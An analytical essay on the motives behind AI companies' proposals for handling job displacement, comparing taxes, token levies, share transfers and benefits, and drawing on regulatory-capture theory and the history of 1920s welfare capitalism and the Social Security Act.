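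Voters are unlikely to support a law whose only purpose is to hurt a company's competitors, so the company needs allies with better reasons. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) names such alliances after two groups that supported American laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they opposed drinking, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted their legal competitors closed. Yandle had joined a government agency in 1976 expecting to save industry from costly rules, and was surprised to meet industry representatives who feared losing them.

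In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude". One limitation is that an outsider cannot identify the bootleggers by their support for the law, because the Baptists support it too. Their positions on the details of the law may help distinguish them. A bootlegger wants the bars closed but does not want more police looking for illegal whiskey. Similarly, a company that backs regulation for its effect on rivals will probably favour the parts that burden others and resist strict enforcement against itself.

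Anthropic's insistence that any rules on the pace of displacement should apply to every firm is compatible with a motive to burden smaller rivals. Yandle remarked that uniform rules have a "false ring of fairness". For example, a reporting duty that cost every developer $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earned $20 billion, but half the revenue of one that earned $40 million. Other proposals fit this motive badly because they spare smaller companies. Altman's tax would have exempted companies below a certain size, and a tax that Anthropic listed in 2025 would fall only on the AI revenue of very large firms.

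AI policy experts have not seen using regulation against competitors as companies' main motive. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) drew on 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024, and only three touched on it. One expert thought AI developers did not yet have enough of a business to bother, which is no longer true. Another said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, since the expense already keeps most newcomers out. A former congressional staffer suspected that large companies might want to turn what they already do into law. They would then have little new to pay for, while their competitors would have to catch up.

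### Capture

The idea that firms want regulation is older than either of these theories. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that "as a rule" an industry acquires its regulation, and that it works mainly for the industry's benefit. He expected powerful industries to ask for protection from new competitors more often than for money, because they would have to share any subsidy with the newcomers it attracted. American oil refiners, for example, had obtained import quotas that cost consumers $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Stigler regarded laws that hurt an industry, such as special taxes on whiskey and playing cards, as exceptions.

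Other scholars call this regulatory capture, a phrase that does not appear in Stigler's article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. An essay in ProMarket says that Stigler "overclaims" with the words "as a rule". A bigger problem is his view that researchers should infer a law's purpose from its effects, by looking at who gains and who loses. Nearly every law benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for a winner will find one whether or not the winner influenced the law.

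Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore set stricter tests. To show that an industry has captured a policy, a critic should:

- say what the public interest requires, precisely enough that someone could prove the claim wrong;
- show that the policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry intended this, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

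Showing that a company had a motive or benefited is not enough to prove regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss compare the evidence in many accounts of capture to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father's murder, which would give the police good reason to question the son but not enough evidence to convict him.

Philip Wallach, reviewing the book, called this definition "exceptionally demanding" and noted that Carpenter and Moss doubt whether any case meets it without controversy. They accept that it may miss some real capture. Industries rarely write down that they intend to harm the public, so failing the third test is weak evidence that an industry is innocent.

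Critics of AI companies often use "capture" more loosely. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) says that letting firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google significantly influence policy is a form of capture. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 patterns of capture and found 249 instances in 100 articles chosen from around the time of the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common. The count is useful evidence of the tactics that reporters and researchers encounter, but it does not show that the arguments were wrong or that they changed any policy.

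A white paper cannot pass Carpenter and Moss's second test, because it changes no policy. The danger comes later, when officials settle the details, so it matters whom a proposal would involve in settling them. OpenAI wants government and AI companies to decide together how to fund the public wealth fund, which would give the companies a say in how much they pay. Anthropic asks for better-funded statistical agencies, which would reduce the companies' influence by making government less dependent on their data.

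Capture can also mean weaker rules. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive" capture, and think it has been more typical of recent decades than the barriers against newcomers that worried Stigler. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think companies had captured US AI policy, but they worried more about weak or absent regulation than about too much. If AI companies want weak regulation, proposing an expensive programme for the distant future may be a way to get it without spending much.

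### Legitimacy and the agenda

People who resent AI companies can vote for politicians who promise to restrain them, so a company has reason to accept some costs in exchange for legitimacy. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported that OpenAI released its industrial policy paper on the same day that *The New Yorker* published a long investigation questioning Altman's trustworthiness. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, points to growing competition and an approaching stock market listing. I would not put much weight on this timing. A large AI company is nearly always facing bad press, a rival's new model or a fundraising round, so almost any release date could look suspicious.

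The content of a proposal is a slightly better guide to a company's motives. A company that mainly wants approval would probably propose popular ideas and leave out who pays for them. OpenAI's proposal for a shorter working week with no loss of pay fits that description, but Anthropic's mention of broad consumption taxes does not, because shoppers would notice them. Warning people that AI may take their jobs is also a poor way to win approval, although it does advertise how capable the product is.

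A more specific aim is to control the agenda, because a company that can influence which problems and remedies officials spend their time on does not need to win an argument. Experts raised agenda-setting in 15 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, compared with 13 for direct advocacy and four for donations and gifts. They described companies that host workshops on which AI risks matter most, or that publish voluntary standards which then become the starting point for legislation. The former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have all the figures and officials have few.

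The worry about displacement is that remedies for the 2030s will crowd out duties that companies could take on now. A committee that is busy designing a wealth fund has less time to decide what AI companies must disclose about their customers' job cuts. Energy is a clearer example. OpenAI's paper says that data centres should pay their own energy costs, but Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* objects that it leaves out the disclosures communities would need to check whether data centres do so. It calls the energy proposals "more like a rhetorical shield" than a real commitment. I find this persuasive, because companies could publish such figures without waiting for superintelligence or a new tax system.

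A company that asks for immediate obligations on itself is harder to accuse of distraction. Anthropic does this by calling for mandatory reporting by AI developers. OpenAI's paper also contains some near-term measures. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, whom Goldman quotes, praised its suggestions on auditing and incident reporting, though these concern safety more than jobs.

### Sincere motives

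Company leaders may believe what they write. The best evidence is Altman's 2021 tax plan, which he published when few people were asking for one. The plan is weaker evidence about OpenAI in 2026, because the company left that tax out of its paper. Either Altman has changed his mind, or OpenAI no longer finds it convenient to repeat the idea.

Sincere staff can also influence a company whose leaders care less. AI companies compete for researchers who could easily work elsewhere, so if enough researchers worry about what their models will do to other people's jobs, managers have a commercial reason to show concern. The company's support for its proposals should then last as long as it needs those researchers, which may not be long if AI takes over more of the research. Outsiders seldom see this pressure unless employees resign or protest in public.

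The people Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how sincere companies are. One thought that some companies could be fully committed to putting public health and safety first. The leader of a think tank said that some support for regulation might be genuine, but that more self-interested actors can co-opt it, by accident or on purpose. These are outsiders' impressions, since Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

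A sincere company may still refuse to act alone because it faces a collective-action problem. Every company would prefer that all of them hold back, but each does better by going ahead. Suppose two AI companies can each either sell their products at full speed or slow down to give workers time to adapt. The table gives invented scores for how one company's managers would rate each outcome, counting both profit and their dislike of causing harm.

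| | Rival slows down | Rival goes at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | 8 | 3 |
| **Company goes at full speed** | 10 | 6 |

The company scores higher by going at full speed, whatever the rival does. The rival's managers reason the same way, so both end up with 6 when they could have had 8. A law that made both slow down would get them the 8. A company in this position can honestly say that it favours a rule but won't follow it until its competitors have to. Anthropic gives essentially this reason for wanting rules on the pace of displacement to bind everyone.

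A cartel could have the same scores. Two companies that cared only about profit might also prefer to sell less and charge more, and need a law to stop each other from cheating. Salop and Scheffman noted that a measure that raises every firm's costs can increase the whole industry's profits if newcomers cannot enter and customers have few alternatives.

One way to tell whether a company wants to protect workers or form a cartel is to ask who would receive the money. Stigler observed that quotas on imported oil gave the gains to the industry, while a tariff would have given them to the Treasury. By the same logic, a cartel should want government to limit how much AI each company may sell and let the companies keep the extra revenue from higher prices. A company that wants to protect workers should be at least as happy with a tax that slows sales by the same amount and pays for support for those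 workers.

The collective-action argument applies to steps that would lose a company customers, such as withholding a product from employers who plan lay-offs, but not to publishing data on displacement or supporting a bill that would bind all its competitors. If a company opposed a workable bill that met its own conditions, that would be strong evidence that competition was not what had been holding it back.

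### One paper, several motives

Several features of OpenAI's paper have both a sincere explanation and a strategic one.

| Feature | If OpenAI is sincere | If OpenAI is positioning itself |
|---|---|---|
| It describes the ideas as "early and exploratory" | Nobody knows yet how bad displacement will be | Critics have nothing definite to hold it to |
| It asks government to act | A company that acted alone would lose business | The costs come later, if at all |
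| Companies help decide how to fund the wealth fund | Government needs to know what they can afford | They can keep their contributions small |
| It pays outsiders to develop the ideas | It wants better ideas | It wants friends among researchers |

An outsider can infer little about OpenAI's motives from its grants. The company offered up to $100,000 in funding and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, and by June it had received more than 400 responses to the paper. A company that wanted to improve its proposals would do this. But experts in ten of Wei and colleagues' interviews named influence over academics as one of the industry's methods, and they noted that companies can fund people who already agree with them without having to change anyone's opinion.

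Suppose an outsider initially thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or to be positioning itself. If 90% of sincere companies and 80% of the others would publish such a paper, seeing it should raise the outsider's estimate that the company is sincere from 50% to only about 53%.

The readers Goldman interviewed or quoted had different opinions of the paper. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, thought it was a useful contribution but called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the debate. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, gave the company credit for writing the ideas down, but she remembered hearing all of them at the Senate's nine AI forums in 2023 and 2024 and found no mechanism for putting them into practice. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" and said the industry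 should instead put its lobbying and political money behind such an agenda.

Calvin thought it "a real improvement" on earlier, vaguer documents. But he had doubts because of Leading the Future, a political action committee that has campaigned against the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Its biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Calvin complained that the committee was attacking politicians for promoting policies that OpenAI now says it supports.

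## Who would pay and who would gain under the companies' plans?

A firm that pays a tax usually recovers part of it from someone else, for instance by raising its prices. Economists call the final division of the cost its incidence. In a competitive market, customers bear roughly this share of a small sales tax:

*s* ÷ (*s* + *d*)

If a 1% rise in price makes sellers offer *s*% more and customers buy *d*% less, customers bear *s*/(*s* + *d*) of a tax on AI sales. If *s* is 3 and *d* is 1, they bear three-quarters of it. AI has only a few large sellers, so the formula is a rough guide at best. But a tax that politicians describe as falling on AI companies could fall mostly on the people and businesses that use AI.

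| Instrument | Who pays | Who gains | Demand for AI | Smaller AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits from general revenue | Taxpayers, now or later | Displaced workers; employers that cut jobs | Little change | No direct effect |
| Training grants | Taxpayers | Some workers; employers that would have paid for the training anyway | Higher if the training is in using AI | Worse off if courses use a large company's products |
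| Higher capital gains tax | Investors who sell at a profit | Whoever receives the spending | Almost no change | Slightly harder to attract investors and staff |
| Token levy | Customers and AI companies' shareholders | Whoever receives the spending | Lower | Better off if exempt |
| Donated shares | Existing shareholders | Citizens | No change | May compete with a company that the state part-owns |
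| Subsidised AI access and energy | Taxpayers | AI companies and subsidised users | Higher | Depends on who wins the contracts |

### Benefits, training and capital gains

Anthropic's most detailed proposals, for longer unemployment insurance and monthly relief payments, would cost the AI companies very little. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) lists three ways to fund support for people who lose their jobs: taxing people who still have jobs, raising taxes on everybody, or raising taxes on people with high incomes. Under the first, a nurse would help support a paralegal who had lost her job to AI, while the company that sold the AI would contribute almost nothing. The government could borrow instead, but the Congressional Budget Office already expects federal debt to grow from 101% of GDP to 175% over thirty years.

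Employers would gain too. American firms normally pay more into unemployment insurance if they dismiss more staff, but they would pay nothing extra for benefits that came out of general revenue.

Some of the money for wage insurance could also reach employers, because workers who receive it may accept lower wages. The federal programme for workers displaced by imports used to pay people aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, subject to a cap. Someone whose pay fell from $48,000 to $40,000 would have received $4,000 a year, and so might have accepted an offer she would otherwise have refused. The research Dynan and colleagues cite suggests this is not a big problem. Eligible workers were more likely to find jobs, and their long-run earnings were about the same as other workers'.

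Training has a more mixed record. The import programme's training and other support raised workers' earnings, but the gain had faded after ten years. Programmes that screen applicants and train them for industries with local vacancies have done better. If a grant pays for a bad course, the provider still gets its money, while the worker loses several months.

A higher capital gains tax would fall on anyone who sells an asset at a profit, including the founders, employees and investors of AI companies, but not on the companies themselves. Owners can postpone the tax by not selling, and their heirs never owe it on gains made before the inheritance. Dynan and colleagues allow for this by assuming an effective rate of only 9% for the richest fifth of households. If Congress raised the rate without changing the inheritance rule, founders could still avoid the tax by never selling.

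How the government taxes capital could greatly affect what it can afford. In Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive scenario, AI adds a percentage point a year to productivity growth, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth. Because the government would tax that income at only about 15%, federal debt after thirty years would be lower by 49% of GDP. If the same households received the extra income partly as wages and paid their usual rate of 25.9%, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP.

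### Taxing tokens

A token levy would affect an AI company's sales more directly than any of the other proposals. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose adding a percentage to the customer's bill, which the company would pass to the government of the country where the customer is. They name two costs, the amount customers would end up paying and the useful activity the levy would prevent, but nobody has yet measured either. To protect small developers, they would exempt AI companies below a revenue threshold.

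Irwin and colleagues would also exempt business customers from the token tax, following Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. The usual argument is that taxing what businesses buy, unlike taxing what people consume, leads businesses to produce things in more expensive ways. But most displacement would come from business use. A law firm that replaced a paralegal with AI would pay no tax, while a tenant who asked a chatbot about her lease would. Irwin and colleagues present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers, but with the business exemption it would do very little to achieve this.

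Even a levy that included businesses might not save many jobs. Suppose an employer can replace a clerk who costs $60,000 a year with AI that costs $10,000. A 5% levy, passed on in full, would raise the price of the AI to only $10,500, so the clerk would still lose her job. The levy would be more likely to save jobs where AI was only slightly cheaper than a person, and it would raise money in either case. Korinek and Lockwood see some role for taxing machines to steer inventors towards tools that help workers, but only while work still pays reasonably well.

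Enforcing the levy would take more than reading a bill, because an AI company could under-report tokens, especially those a model produces while reasoning, which customers never see. Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers to check the count, but that is a weak safeguard where one company, such as Google, owns both the model and the cloud. A business that ran a freely available model on its own computers would owe nothing, because it would be buying no tokens. A high levy would therefore push customers towards free models, whoever makes them.

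### Shares and subsidies

Who pays for giving the public AI shares depends on how the shares are acquired. If a company donates new shares, its existing shareholders own a smaller part of it, and customers pay nothing. If the government buys the shares, taxpayers pay, and the purchases may push up the price, which would benefit the AI companies' owners. Anthropic's proposal to let investment accounts hold AI shares would allow either method.

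The public's gain also depends on which shares it gets. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model an economy in which AI can do every essential task. Software is then plentiful, but the supply of computing hardware and robots limits growth, so nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of those machines. A fund that held only AI developers' shares might miss most of that income. OpenAI's proposed fund is less exposed to this risk because it would also invest in companies that use AI.

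Unlike the other proposals, subsidised access and energy would increase the companies' sales. Government would pay for AI in schools and libraries, and the money would go to the developers it chose, probably the large ones. Subsidies for the electricity grid would help every data centre, but large companies use the most power. Salvaggio points out that OpenAI moves straight from the needs of "underserved communities" to faster construction of energy infrastructure, even though data centres harm those communities most directly. A student who gets a useful AI tutor does gain something, but a company that sells AI tutors is badly placed to judge whether she would gain more from a better-staffed school.

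### A levy compared with a share transfer

A company might have annual revenue of $50 billion and a value of $850 billion, about what investors thought OpenAI was worth this spring. The government could charge it 5% of its revenue every year, or the company could hand over 5% of its shares once.

| | 5% revenue levy | One-off 5% share transfer |
|---|---|---|
| What the public receives | $2.5 billion a year in cash | $42.5 billion in shares |
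| What the company pays in cash | $2.5 billion a year, some of it recovered from customers | Nothing |
| If revenue doubles and the company's value stays the same | $5 billion a year | Still $42.5 billion in shares |
| If the company's value halves and revenue stays the same | $2.5 billion a year | $21.25 billion in shares |
| If the company collapses after four years of steady revenue | $10 billion, already collected | Nothing, unless the fund has sold |

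The share transfer looks far more generous, since it equals 17 years of the levy at today's revenue. But nobody would value the company at $850 billion unless they expected its revenue to grow a lot. If revenue grew by 30% a year, the levy would have raised more than $42.5 billion by the end of the seventh year. (The shares would probably have gained value by then too.)

A fairer comparison measures both against the company's profits. Suppose the company eventually makes a profit of $50 billion a year on revenue of $200 billion. The levy would then raise $10 billion a year, while a 5% shareholder's part of the profit would be $2.5 billion. If customers bear three-quarters of the levy, the other shareholders lose $2.5 billion a year under either plan. The public gets four times as much from the levy, and customers pay the extra $7.5 billion. The company would still prefer to give away shares,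 because the levy would raise its prices and reduce its sales.

A company that is losing money has an even stronger reason to prefer the transfer. It would have to pay the levy in cash even if it made no profit, but it could issue new shares without spending any. To give a fund 5% of the company, it would issue about 5.3 new shares for every 100 existing ones, which would reduce an investor's 10% stake to 9.5%.

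Displaced workers need cash, however. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a policy blog post, points out that a government can get cash from shares only by selling them or collecting dividends, and technology companies pay very small dividends. At a yield of 0.5%, the $42.5 billion stake would bring in about $210 million a year. At $7,000 a person, the amount suggested in one of the plans that Anthropic listed in 2025, this would help about 30,000 displaced workers a year, compared with about 357,000 under the levy.

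Neither comes close to paying for a basic income. Dynan and colleagues estimate that giving everyone $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion. Altman has reportedly suggested that all leading US developers each contribute a 5% stake (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake*, 2026), but even several stakes of this size would be small compared with that cost. A $42.5 billion stake would be worth about $125 for each American, while Norway's oil fund holds more than $390,000 for each Norwegian.

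### Do the plans get vaguer as they get more expensive?

If the companies were mainly protecting themselves, their proposals should be vaguer the more they would cost the company making them. Much of what they published in 2026 fits this pattern. Google named 24 bills, none of which would tax it. Anthropic described the relief payments it proposed in detail, including who should get more, but said it was not ready to advocate particular taxes. OpenAI gave a figure for the shorter working week that other employers would have to adopt, but not for the tax on automated labour.

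Anthropic's conditional support for slowing displacement, however, is evidence that saving money isn't the only reason its proposals are vague. Rules that limited how fast employers could replace workers might cost the company much more than a 5% levy, because they could prevent some sales entirely. Yet Anthropic was more definite about when these rules might start and whom they should bind than about any tax, though it left open what the rules would be.

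Two other cases don't fit the pattern of companies being vaguer about proposals that would cost them more. Altman's 2021 plan would have cost its author the most of any proposal, yet it was also the most precise. OpenAI was vague about automatically expanding the safety net, which would cost it almost nothing. The reported 5% offer is harder to classify. It specifies a figure, but Cameron cites a later press report that Altman had privately denied any such plan.

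The companies may also have an innocent reason to be vague about taxes, because taxes are hard to design. Scholars quoted in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) doubted that governments could define or administer a tax on robots. Dynan and colleagues, who have no AI product to sell, call deciding what counts as an AI firm a "daunting challenge," and they don't recommend a rate for any new tax either. But they describe specific changes that would need no new definitions and that the AI companies could easily have endorsed, such as a higher corporate tax rate and an end to the inheritance rule on capital gains.

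Overall, the companies are vaguer about taxes on themselves than about benefits that others would fund, but the pattern is too uneven across their proposals to show that they are vague because of the cost to them.

### How the plans compare with economists' work

Korinek is no longer an outside economist. When *Public finance in the age of AI* came out, Brookings disclosed on its page for the paper that he held an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council and that the company had no input into the analysis. In March 2026 he joined Anthropic's new research institute while on leave from the University of Virginia, according to Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026). Irwin, Wu and Barez are independent of the companies but work in engineering, so Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner are the best check on the companies' plans.

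Their list of options overlaps heavily with Anthropic's. It includes longer unemployment insurance, wage insurance, training, public jobs in care, a basic income, taxes on capital and AI use, a public wealth fund and individual accounts. It also includes shorter working weeks, OpenAI's best-known idea about work. So the companies' remedies would be familiar to economists.

Dynan and colleagues give more attention to keeping people in work. They consider abolishing payroll taxes, which would make it about 15% cheaper to employ someone, and letting people retire earlier to free up jobs. They also cite a survey that asked 12,000 Americans how people should get an income if machines did nearly all paid work. In that survey, 39% chose a guaranteed public job and 31% chose a monthly payment to every adult. Anthropic concentrates on financial support, so it may be offering people their second choice.

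Economists disagree about which taxes to use. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing consumption once AI has displaced a lot of labour, because a steady consumption tax does not discourage saving. They show that a 25% tax on spending is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages and existing wealth. But an AI billionaire who reinvests everything pays nothing until the money is spent. Growiec and colleagues prefer to tax capital directly and share out the proceeds. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax "rents", meaning profits beyond what a company needs to make an investment worthwhile. Korinek and Lockwood expect a concentrated AI industry to earn a lot of rents, and in theory government could take nearly all of them without discouraging investment. But it is hard to tell rents from a fair reward for taking a risk.

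Korinek and Lockwood want public shareholding to start before displacement is severe and token taxes to come later. Anthropic's list changed in the same direction between October 2025 and June 2026. The company may have learned from good research by one of its advisers, though it may also have found the recommendation to delay token taxes convenient.

### What the companies leave out

None of the main proposals from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would make AI developers liable for displacement, break up or restrain dominant AI companies, pay people for the work used to train models, or strengthen unions' right to bargain. OpenAI comes closest to the last of these by proposing a formal channel for workers to discuss AI with management, but this would give workers a right to be consulted rather than a stronger right to refuse.

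The economists mostly leave these out too. Dynan and colleagues say they do not examine regulation of AI, which is reasonable in a paper about the federal budget. OpenAI's omission is harder to justify, because it called its paper an industrial policy and covered subjects as varied as childcare and power lines.

The missing measures would mostly change who earns the money in the first place, so the AI companies or their customers would bear the cost directly. Bargaining rights have the clearest historical case. Irwin and colleagues note that British wages stagnated between about 1790 and 1830 while output per worker rose quickly. They cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that workers share in such gains only if they have enough power to claim them. Strong unions would make employers share more of what they saved by using AI, and some employers would adopt it more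 slowly.

The other omissions are less straightforward. Stronger competition would reduce AI companies' profits and help small developers, but it would also make AI cheaper, which could speed up displacement. Payment for training data would compensate writers and artists, but large companies could afford the licences more easily than start-ups. Liability for displacement would be radical, because the law does not normally make inventors compensate people whose skills their inventions have made less valuable. A company could give respectable reasons for rejecting all of these policies, but so far the companies have mostly not discussed them, so legislators will have to look elsewhere for the arguments.

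### Marketing, insurance and a regulator that owns shares

Salvaggio calls OpenAI's paper a "policymercial", meaning marketing copy in the form of policy. His best example is the proposal to help workers start companies with AI handling the overheads. The proposal gives state and federal government no particular role, and OpenAI sells the product the new businesses would need. He also objects that the wealth fund would enrol every citizen in "a generative AI mutual fund" and make social programmes depend on the industry's success.

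He is right about the start-up proposal and the subsidised access. But a higher capital gains tax would not help the companies sell AI, and the revenue would be just as useful if they supported the tax to look generous. Korinek and Lockwood also make a good case for tying the public to the industry, because shares can work as insurance. If AI takes over much of the work, the shares would become valuable just as wages fall, and if AI disappoints, they would be worth little but most people would still have jobs. This only works if the fund owns the companies that profit, and it does not justify making monthly unemployment benefits depend on the stock market.

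In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) thinks that giving up 5% of their shares may work as insurance for the AI companies. In return, they might get a government that was reluctant to regulate them, willing to keep out Chinese competitors, and interested in their survival if they kept losing money. He doubts that the public would get a windfall like Norway's from oil, because OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to make a profit.

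The best answer to him is that a gift of shares cannot by itself lose the public money. If the companies fail, the shares become worthless, but the government paid nothing for them. It would also remain free to regulate the companies, tax them and buy from their competitors. The danger is that the government might try to protect its shares by rescuing the companies at a cost of far more than $42.5 billion, or by banning foreign models and leaving customers paying higher prices. A government might take either step for national security reasons without owning shares, so it would be hard to prove afterwards that the stake was to blame.

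Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) noted that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a vested interest when it decided whether to limit a release. Washington had delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model days before Tom's Hardware reported OpenAI's offer. If a delay cut the value of an $850 billion company by 10%, a 5% shareholder would lose $4.25 billion. An essay in The Asset sees the same conflict of interest in antitrust and content rules, and warns of AI firms that become "too big to fail".

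However, the government already has a stake in every profitable company because it taxes profits. Out of each $100 of profit, the federal corporate tax takes up to $21, and a 5% shareholder has a claim on less than $4 of the remaining $79. A 5% stake would therefore add about a fifth to the financial interest the government already has in companies it regulates. The shares might still change how officials behave, because a fall in the share price is visible the same day, while lost tax revenue takes longer to notice.

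Senator Sanders's bill would take 50% of the voting shares in US AI companies and have a commission use the votes to block harmful decisions. Cameron replies that Congress can regulate AI companies without owning them, and that a fund which sells its shares to pay for benefits gives up its votes. The opposite approach is a passive fund with no votes, although Dynan and colleagues note that its safeguards might erode over time. Individual accounts would keep officials further from the shares, but would give millions of voters a reason to dislike any rule that reduced their balances. A levy could also discourage regulation, because a government that relied on it would lose revenue whenever it restricted the use of AI.

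## What happened when earlier companies backed help for workers?

Over the past century, American employers have backed pensions, retraining funds and even a guaranteed income, with motives as mixed as those of AI companies now. There are records of what they offered and of most of what workers eventually got.

### Company benefits in the 1920s

Historians use the term welfare capitalism for benefits that employers provide and control, such as pensions, insurance, housing loans and paid holidays. Klein (2004), in *The Politics of Economic Security*, describes it as a way for American firms to deflect unions and government regulation, which would make it an early form of forestalling. Moriguchi (2003), in *Did American Welfare Capitalists Breach Their Implicit Contracts?*, counts at least 200 firms that offered a comprehensive set of these benefits by the end of the 1920s. These firms employed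 about 1.5 million people, or 15% of US production workers.

Those workers had no legal right to the benefits. Employers printed the rules in handbooks but kept the power to change or end a plan and to decide who qualified. When the Morris Packing Company failed in 1923, it stopped paying pensions. Its employees sued, but the courts ruled that they had no claim against the company, as BenefitsPRO (2017) recounts.

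Moriguchi's explanation of why firms might keep such promises anyway is reputation. If a firm breaks its word, its workers put in less effort, stop learning skills that are useful only there, and join outside unions. In a simplified version of the model, the firm keeps its promise as long as

*G* < *L* × *w* ÷ (1 − *w*)

where *G* is what it would save by breaking the promise now, *L* is what it would lose every year afterwards, and *w* is how much it values a dollar next year compared with a dollar today.

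Suppose that ending a benefit would save a firm $10 million now but cost it $2 million a year, starting next year, in lost effort and loyalty. In good times, the firm values next year's dollar at 90 cents. The future losses are then worth $18 million today, so it keeps the benefit. In a depression, it may be so short of cash that it values next year's dollar at 80 cents. The losses are then worth $8 million, so it ends the benefit. A firm is therefore most likely to break a promise that rests on its reputation during a depression, when workers most need the help.

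Moriguchi compared this prediction with the records of 14 large manufacturers known for their benefits. The companies kept wages and employment fairly steady until early 1931, but by 1932 most were cutting both. Seven of them, including Ford, General Motors and General Electric, cut their workforces by 50% to 80%. Most of their share-ownership plans, profit-sharing schemes and housing loans also ended. General Motors, Ford and US Steel broke the most promises, while Procter & Gamble, Kodak, Du Pont, IBM and Standard Oil of New Jersey largely kept theirs.

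Most of the firms that kept their promises had an easier Depression. IBM had made relatively weak commitments, but its business hardly suffered and it was the only one of the 14 firms to add staff. But General Electric and General Motors behaved differently even though both lost 60% to 70% of their sales. General Electric had given employee representatives a part in running its benefits, and by 1929 it had put more than $12 million into a pension trust. It kept its pension plan unchanged throughout the Depression and started an unemployment fund. General Motors had fewer such safeguards and dropped more of its programmes. Fourteen firms are too few to show how much the safeguards mattered in general, but the money General Electric set aside before the crash helps explain why its pension survived.

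Company pensions did better than most other benefits. According to Workforce's *The Rise and Fall of Employer Sponsored Pension Plans*, only 3% of workers with company pensions saw their plans discontinued between 1929 and 1932. But Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, estimate that private plans outside the railways covered at most 5% of the civilian workforce. The plans almost never specified an amount, and employers could generally withhold the money at will. A surviving plan also didn't help workers who lost their jobs before they qualified for it.

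Company benefits probably did little to forestall legislation. No state passed old-age, health or unemployment insurance before 1929, but Hacker and Pierson attribute this mainly to the states' fear that employers would invest elsewhere. With legislation so unlikely, employers had little need to offer benefits to prevent it. Once the Depression had made legislation a serious threat, the firms that had broken the most promises went through the biggest changes in how they dealt with their workers. General Motors, Ford and US Steel ended up with detailed union contracts that allowed an outside arbitrator to settle disputes.

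### Business and the Social Security Act

The Social Security Act of 1935 created compulsory old-age and unemployment insurance, along with federal money for state aid to poor children and old people. For the old-age insurance, employers and workers each paid 1% of wages at first, and the combined rate was due to rise from 2% to 6% by 1948. Covered employers had to pay whether or not they supported the law.

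A few prominent employers supported the Social Security Act of 1935. Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak, for instance, was one of five employers on a council that advised the committee drafting the bill. Scholars still argue about how much this support mattered.

The political scientist Peter Swenson thinks business support for Social Security mattered a lot. He argues that the reformers designed the law so that important firms would come to like it after it took effect. Firms that already paid for pensions would gain an advantage when the law imposed similar costs on their competitors. Swenson therefore believes that many more employers favored the law than the few who supported it publicly, and he takes business's later acceptance of Social Security as a sign that the reformers had judged employers correctly. Domhoff, a sociologist who studies the American business elite, also argues from archival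 sources that the supporters played more than a minor role.

Hacker and Pierson reply that most of this support was really resignation. Folsom himself estimated that only about 5% of employers favoured anything like Social Security. The National Association of Manufacturers opposed the bill from the beginning, and the US Chamber of Commerce came out against it in May 1935 after trying to negotiate. The employers on the council asked for a different way of funding unemployment insurance and for workers to contribute to it, but got neither. More than 100 companies reportedly backed the Clark amendment, which would have let firms with their own pensions opt out of the old-age insurance. The Senate adopted the amendment but dropped it when President Roosevelt and the House objected.

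The most telling evidence is what employers said in private. In October 1934 Robert Lund, chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers, told a group of employers that he thought members of the business council that advised the Commerce Department almost unanimously wanted to oppose unemployment insurance. But he said they were inclined "to support something which they themselves don't believe in" to make it as bearable as possible. He asked his listeners not to repeat this.

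Swenson's best evidence for his account of the reformers' thinking is a statement by Edwin Witte, the law's chief architect. Witte warned that violent opposition from either employers or unions would probably cause trouble later, but in the same statement he said that unemployment insurance could very probably pass "whether a single employer is for it or not". He also recalled that the drafting committee had paid little attention to private pension plans, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the law was designed to please the firms that had them.

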